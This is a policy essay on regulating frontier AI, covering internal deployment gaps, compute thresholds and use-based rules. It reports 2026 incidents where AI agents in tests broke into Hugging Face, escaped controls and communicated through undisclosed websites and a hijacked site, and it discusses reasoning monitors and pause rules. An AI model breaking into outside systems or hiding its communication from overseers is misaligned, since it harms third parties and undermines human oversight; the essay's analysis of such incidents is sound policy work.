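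The effects spread well beyond the two companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged faster encryption upgrades, starting immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity shares soared while investors tried to work out how serious the threat was. Anthropic had added to the confusion earlier that week by announcing a separate attack on the newer standards, though independent cryptographers considered that attack impractical.

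A bank will have to upgrade its encryption even if it has never bought anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. Until it does, an attacker could record its encrypted messages and read them later, once someone works out how to exploit the weakness in the encryption.

Secrecy seems sensible here. Researchers who find a flaw in one company's software can tell the company and wait for a repair, but a flaw in mathematics can't be repaired. Everyone who relies on it has to switch to something else, which takes time. In July Anthropic had openly published two other cryptographic findings, an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and said that neither affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to have based how much it disclosed on how dangerous each finding was.

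Still, other people had to rely on the companies to handle the discovery well. A less careful developer might have published its methods to impress investors, or kept quiet and sold the findings. Controls on customer access to the model would not have prevented either. Even careful companies can't keep such knowledge to themselves for long. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it also means there may be little time to switch.

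### Three gaps in the law

Lawmakers have begun to address what happens inside AI companies. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined four adopted or proposed frameworks: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). They found three gaps in how the frameworks treat internal deployment. It may be unclear whether the rules apply, systems can change between assessments, and regulators may lack the information they need.

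| Framework | Does it apply? | When does it require a new look? | What do regulators learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, if a company puts a system into service for its "own use"; there is a narrow exemption for scientific research | After a material change, which the provider judges | Detailed model reports only once a model is on the market |
| SB 53 | To models a company uses "extensively" inside, a term the law doesn't define | Every three months, plus changes that meet the company's own criteria | Summaries of risk assessments, without the underlying data |
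| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, but only to models with a link to New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a register of developers |
| AIREA | Developers must share information, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release | Annual updates to Congress | Code, data and weights on request, if regulators know whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper trace all three gaps to the way governments regulate ordinary products. A car maker designs a car, tests it and then sells it, so the sale is a natural point for a check. But an internal AI system can be in use while its developer is still changing it. Engineers might assess a system in January and then adjust it daily through February. By March it could be considerably more capable, although no single change was big enough for the company to report.

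Regulators' lack of information about internal models is probably the hardest gap to close. Under AIREA, they could demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first need to know that the company had a model that warranted the request. A model that stays inside a company may escape the outside attention that products on sale get from users, reviewers and journalists. New York's register helps by identifying developers, but it doesn't list their internal systems.

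The whole OpenAI episode could have fitted between two quarterly summaries, since the security alert came 68 days after the company's agents left their first message on 12 May 2026. Both state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But these deadlines couldn't have helped with Anthropic's January 2026 case while nobody at the company knew about it.

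Regulators could instead apply the rules to internal systems based on how the company uses them, such as whether it relies on their work or gives them access to sensitive infrastructure. That would match the danger better, but regulators would still depend on companies to describe their systems honestly. Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally. Such a limit would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless systems that handle a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs only briefly.

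### Controls inside the company, and who checks them

Supporters of deployment controls can reasonably reply that companies can apply the tools they use on customers to their own employees and agents. Without waiting for a law, companies can limit who may use a new model, keep it away from sensitive systems, log what it does, and stop it when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's evidence supports this reply. The company repeated the ExploitGym test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring, but more than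 a day's warning is enough to take seriously.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the joint cryptography statement, both companies also promised more safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

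But OpenAI already had much of this technology before July. Its monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests that went wrong. Extending that monitoring to the tests could have prevented or shortened the incident, so it was mainly a management failure. Controls also slow research, and OpenAI says its new ones have come at significant cost. Kwon and Casper warn that competition makes this problem worse, because the first company with a powerful internal model can use it to extend its lead.

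Someone needs to check that the controls are on, and today that is mostly the company itself. In its safety policy, OpenAI had pledged to pause development if its models reached a "critical" level of danger, until it had better controls. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that the July incident appeared to show its models had reached that level. OpenAI paused some training, but its own committees apply the policy, and no outside body could have ordered the pause.

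Invited evaluators are more independent and have been useful. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small, badly designed staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also found its January incident because it was preparing material for METR. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI. In each case, though, the evaluators depended on the company for access.

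State regulators receive summaries but have no independent way to verify them, so employees may be the only people able to report that a company has switched off its monitors. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they speak up, but the RAISE Act has no such protection. An employee would still have to notice the problem, understand that it matters, and risk their career to report it.

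Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were on its own servers. If a developer's internal model instead introduced a hidden flaw into its successor's training, there would be no outside victim to report it, and the developer might sell the successor without knowing about the flaw.

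## What rules on development add, and the case against them

A law could require a developer to search a new model for hidden flaws before selling it and to let an outsider check the search. A contract with a customer can't do this, because the work happens before there is a customer. But rules on development cost money and may target the wrong models. Several writers would rather have governments regulate how people use AI.

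### The case for regulating uses

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology rather than how companies make it. Someone who commits a crime with a computer breaks the law, but no single law governs how companies build computers. Similarly, courts punish people who attack others with hammers, but legislators don't write rules about making hammers.

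Governments regulate how companies make medicines and aircraft because buyers can't judge the danger for themselves and one mistake can kill many people. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is closer to a medicine in this respect than to a hammer, while the reverse is true of a model that drafts marketing emails. One general-purpose model may do both jobs.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that the setting in which a model is used matters more than its power. A big pickup truck is fairly safe when an experienced driver takes it down a city street at 10 miles an hour, while a small Fiat is much more dangerous when a teenager drives it at 90. Likewise, a small model in a sensitive job may do more harm than a very large one that stays in a research lab. They are probably right about everyday harms such as bias and invented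 facts, but the lab is a poor example of a safe place, because a model that OpenAI used only for internal research was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Perault's other main concern is cost. A start-up can't put dozens of lawyers and engineers to work on a complicated law, as a large company can. Suppose complying costs $2 million a year whatever the company's size. That would be 10% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $20 million, and 0.01% for a company with $20 billion. Fewer companies might then build models, which would leave consumers with less choice. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, who would spend less than 0.4% of revenue on the same $2 million.

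Opponents of development rules also point out that models cross borders and escape domestic testing rules, while a law on lending applies to every bank in the country, wherever its model came from.

Opponents can also argue that some rules on development violate American free speech law. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 and treated the source code as speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. A law that required a licence to publish model weights could face a similar challenge.

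The comparison isn't exact, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights. A duty to test a model or protect it from theft also leaves the developer free to publish it. Duties to publish reports carry some legal risk too. In 2024 an appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content.

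### What these writers would have governments do

None of these writers wants to leave everything to providers and buyers. Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade, with technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. A bank that used AI to discriminate against borrowers would face the same penalties as one that discriminated without it. Perault would accept new laws if they addressed a proven risk and did more good than harm.

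Prosecution works best when investigators can identify who did something wrong. It works less well when nobody meant any harm. US hacking law generally applies to people who break in intentionally, but no OpenAI employee seems to have intended the company's test agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Prosecution also usually comes after the damage is done, which is acceptable for most fraud but would be too late to prevent a pandemic.

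Frazier and Reddie oppose using computing power as the main test for regulation, but they still want scrutiny of how developers build models. A model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly at analysing records from rural African clinics, and later fine-tuning can't fully correct this. They therefore want developers to disclose where their training data came from, how old it is, what subjects it covers and how biased the model is. An industry body, like the one that rates video games, or CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could turn this information into ratings, which auditors would check.

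The industry version needs no statute, so it is closer to private control than these writers' other proposals. But it suits a hospital's diagnostic tool much better than a frontier model. For example, a description of the training data would hardly have revealed Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, object to fixed rules, but not to rules on development. If a law bans developers from using race as a variable, for example, a model may still discriminate by inferring race from postcodes, and the ban could make the problem harder for the developer to find. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each company to manage the risks of its own systems by methods it chooses, with people overseeing the work during training, validation and testing as well as use. Lawyers call this management-based regulation.

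One of their own examples shows how human oversight can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. A person sat in the car to take over if the system failed, but was allegedly watching television on a phone. A company's oversight plan can likewise satisfy a regulator while the overseer isn't paying attention, so someone has to check the overseers.

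An essay in Fortune (2026) similarly proposes evaluating AI continuously in real use. A test before release can't cover every task, setting and tool, especially tools that nobody has invented yet. The essay compares AI to driving and practising medicine, which governments regulate without predicting every situation. That's a good reason to keep checking a model after release, but the comparison also supports testing it beforehand, because drivers and doctors have to pass an exam before they start.

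### The case for acting earlier

Anderljung and colleagues made an influential early case for development rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons for governments to act before a model reaches its users: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly once someone copies, steals or publishes them. They proposed safety standards, a duty to tell regulators about frontier models, and enforcement powers that might include licences.

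The evidence since then supports them unevenly:

- **Unexpected abilities:** Developers still struggle to measure what they have built, as Anthropic did with Model 2.
- **Unreliable safeguards:** These have held up better than the 2023 argument might suggest. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though Amazon's researchers found a narrower one.
- **Rapid spread:** Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year at hacking.

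Testing models before release is also harder when the developer doesn't know what a model can do, because its tests may look for the wrong things, as OpenAI found with its flattering version of GPT-4o. But developers don't have to foresee every use to run useful tests for a few extreme dangers, such as serious help with a biological weapon. And a duty to protect the weights from theft is useful even if nobody yet knows what the model can do.

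Jeremie Harris argued in testimony to Canadian legislators, published by openparliament.ca, that some risks come from the model itself. Nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which may help with health care one day and space exploration the next. Harris thought that regulating the more extreme risks use by use would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. A general ban on fraud does cover fraudulent uses nobody has thought of, as supporters of use-based law can point out, but it only makes those uses illegal, and someone still has to stop a person who intends to break the law.

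General-purpose models are hard to regulate because they can be used for so many tasks. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend that policymakers choose their targets more carefully and apply constraints across the AI industry, not only to the model.

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large developers themselves. American law already does this in banking and insurance, where companies change risky products faster than legislators can write rules. A bank supervisor examines how a bank manages its money without approving each loan. An AI supervisor could likewise examine who has access to a developer's weights and whether its monitors are running, whichever model its engineers are testing. This approach would have suited OpenAI's tests in July, which involved several models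 and no customers.

Company rules would also answer much of Perault's complaint about cost, since a start-up would be too small to be covered. But a small company with a cheap training method could build something dangerous and stay outside the law, and an American supervisor would have little power over a developer in Beijing. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose relying on company rules alone, and they leave aside AI built for a single narrow task, so the bank's loan software would still need a law about lending.

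### Computing power as a trigger

Any such law has to define which models or companies it covers. Many legislators have chosen the computing power used in training, because developers can estimate it before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

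Frazier and Reddie predicted that such thresholds would become outdated as developers learned to build more capable models with less compute, and cited DeepSeek's models as an early sign. Anthropic provided much stronger evidence in December 2026, when it disclosed that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and that many of the models took considerably less.

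A reply in the same thread cautions that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, SB 53's threshold would still cover the models that worry people most, but it would miss models that used less compute and also advanced the frontier.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish went further and said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs training threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is one company's account of a rival's model, and outsiders can't easily check it because developers usually keep their training figures secret.

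Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line to 10^25 for models from large developers. That would help for a while. Suppose that developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so it would slip below the new line after about 2.1 years. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, this would take only 1.3 years. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold buys

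years gained = log 10 ÷ log *g*

A lower threshold also covers more companies. David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, said in November that a threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut the 100-fold figure, because if most of its models took less than 10^26 operations, the threshold is less than ten times below them.

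The worry about smaller developers has more merit. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs around $14 million, which is too much for most start-ups but affordable for a rich one. The cost will also fall as chips improve. A revenue or spending test alongside the computing test would exempt most smaller developers and cover a large one like Anthropic, however efficiently it trained each model.

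Regulators could also use computing power only to decide which models deserve a closer look, a role that Frazier and Reddie would accept. Suppose that 200 models exceed the computing threshold, a full safety evaluation costs $2 million, and a quick test costs $50,000. Evaluating every model fully would cost $400 million. If regulators test all 200 quickly and find that only 15 need the full evaluation, the total is $40 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the quick test rarely passes a dangerous model. The EU has a rougher version of this arrangement, since a developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous, and the European Commission can add a model below it.

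Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, could replace computing power as the first test. It comes closer to measuring ability, and developers already record it. But Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and a regulator would need other measurements to detect what reinforcement learning adds.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for proposals to limit AI by international agreement. Several of them rely on inspectors watching the largest computing clusters. As backslashN points out, they assume that smaller, unwatched clusters won't be able to train dangerous models for some time, but those clusters may soon be able to.

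### What the law requires now

The instruments that apply to frontier models differ a lot in what they ask for, and some of them don't bind anyone yet. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Instrument | Before or at release | After release | Duties on buyers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and secure them | Keep managing the risks; report serious incidents | Human oversight, monitoring and records for high-risk uses | Binding. Model duties have applied since August 2025; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
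| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; send the state summaries of internal risks | None | Binding and in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Report incidents within 72 hours | None | Binding from January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government | Nothing published | None | Nominally voluntary |
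| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits | The same framework | None | Signed in September 2026; new California laws normally take effect the following January |

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get an official's permission before releasing a model. The executive order comes closest in practice. A president can act quickly through such an order, but a company can't easily challenge a requirement that isn't official, and the next president can drop it without a vote.

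The buyer's column is nearly empty because American frontier AI laws regulate developers. A bank in California must still obey ordinary laws on lending, privacy and fraud, but SB 53 has no rules on how it supervises its payment agent. In Europe, a bank's duties will depend on what it uses AI for. Software that decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk, but an agent that pays the bank's own suppliers probably doesn't.

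Even a law about models can rely on definitions that suit products better. Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to a death or serious injury, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies this list to the Hugging Face break-in and finds that only harm to property could plausibly fit. The drafters didn't adapt the definition when they added the rules on general-purpose models. A developer whose agents escape from a test and do little damage may therefore not have to report it, although regulators would learn more from that escape than from many accidents that qualify as serious.

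California's laws will also depend on officials to turn general wording into working procedures. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI said that AI wasn't yet improving itself without human direction and that developers shouldn't pursue this until they could do it safely. It also backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent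 jump in capabilities.

Incidents that summer had made voluntary controls harder to defend. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate. The agents had also taken over a German website to use as a message board, and company officials had known about it for weeks without making it public. On the day of Lehane's post, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model breaking into outside systems.

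OpenAI asked for several rules that respond directly to these failures: mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment tests that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also wanted common standards for testing, outside assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. Under the notice rule, officials could have learned about the German website while OpenAI was keeping quiet about it, if the law covered models in testing.

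OpenAI has also backed a federal proposal to make AI companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Anthropic holds a similar position but has drawn more criticism for the details. Its draft of a federal bill, leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The department already shut down Fable in June by other means, so the draft would give that power a clearer legal basis.

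A high bar protects developers from officials who might block a model over minor faults. But it would also rule out intervention in a case like Grok's, where the harm to each person was serious but it might be hard to show that the total reached $1 billion. Legislators would also need to decide how likely the damage has to be. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it "threatens" more than $1 billion.

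Sacks said the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, instead found it too weak. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as legislation, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept.

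Critics often say that large companies support such rules because they can afford them and smaller rivals can't. Stanciuc suspects that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The motive is plausible, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its appeal. But some evidence suggests otherwise. McCandlish says a 10^25 threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models so efficiently. Rules limited to large developers also cost start-ups little.

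The companies may gain more from influencing which government makes the rules. Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress later adopts them nationally. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI's president was at the same time helping to fund a political group that wants Congress to override state AI laws. A national law could raise standards in the many states without a frontier law. But if it were weaker than SB 53 and overrode it, developers in California would have fewer duties than before. A fair assessment of a federal bill would therefore compare it with the state laws it would replace, as well as with having no law.

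A rule can be worth having even if the companies that support it are acting in their own interest. A duty to report escaped agents is useful whether OpenAI supports it out of concern or to reassure investors. Motives matter more for details that are easy to miss, such as who chooses the auditor.

### Legal duties that companies carry out

Law and private control can complement each other. A legislature can decide what a company must achieve and let the company choose the software and staff to achieve it, much as Coglianese and Crum propose.

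SB 53 already lets the state enforce developers' voluntary promises. Each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and breaking it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for companies of this size. If a safeguard costs $20 million a year, a company won't keep it just to avoid a single $1 million fine, though it might to avoid the publicity. A company can also avoid breaking its framework by writing a vague one. A law could require minimum contents, such as live monitoring of every test in which an agent has tools, and let engineers decide how to build the monitor.

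Outside evaluators could check the result if they had a legal right to see internal models and records, and to publish their main findings without the developer's approval. They would also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, an evaluator who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. A regulator could instead collect fees from developers and assign the evaluators itself.

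The dispute over stored prompts could have gone differently if the law had required every provider of a frontier model to be able to detect attacks spread over many requests. One provider might have kept records for 30 days, and another might have run automated checks in the customer's own cloud. Neither could have won customers by dropping the monitoring altogether, which Anthropic feared its rivals might do. Regulators would have needed to test whether each method worked, perhaps by running harmless mock attacks from several accounts.

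For the bank, the law could focus on people outside the contract. If an AI agent froze a customer's account, the customer could have the right to a review by a person within a day. The bank would then decide how many reviewers it needs and when the agent should stop and ask one. The bank already has good reasons to limit what the agent pays suppliers, so legislators could leave those limits to the bank.

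Providers could also carry out emergency orders. A regulator with evidence of serious danger could order a provider to stop it within hours, and the provider could choose whether to add a new classifier, limit access to vetted customers or withdraw the model entirely. The regulator would have to give its reasons in writing, and a court could review them within days. Anthropic could have used that procedure to contest the officials' view of Amazon's technique before its customers had gone 19 days without Fable.
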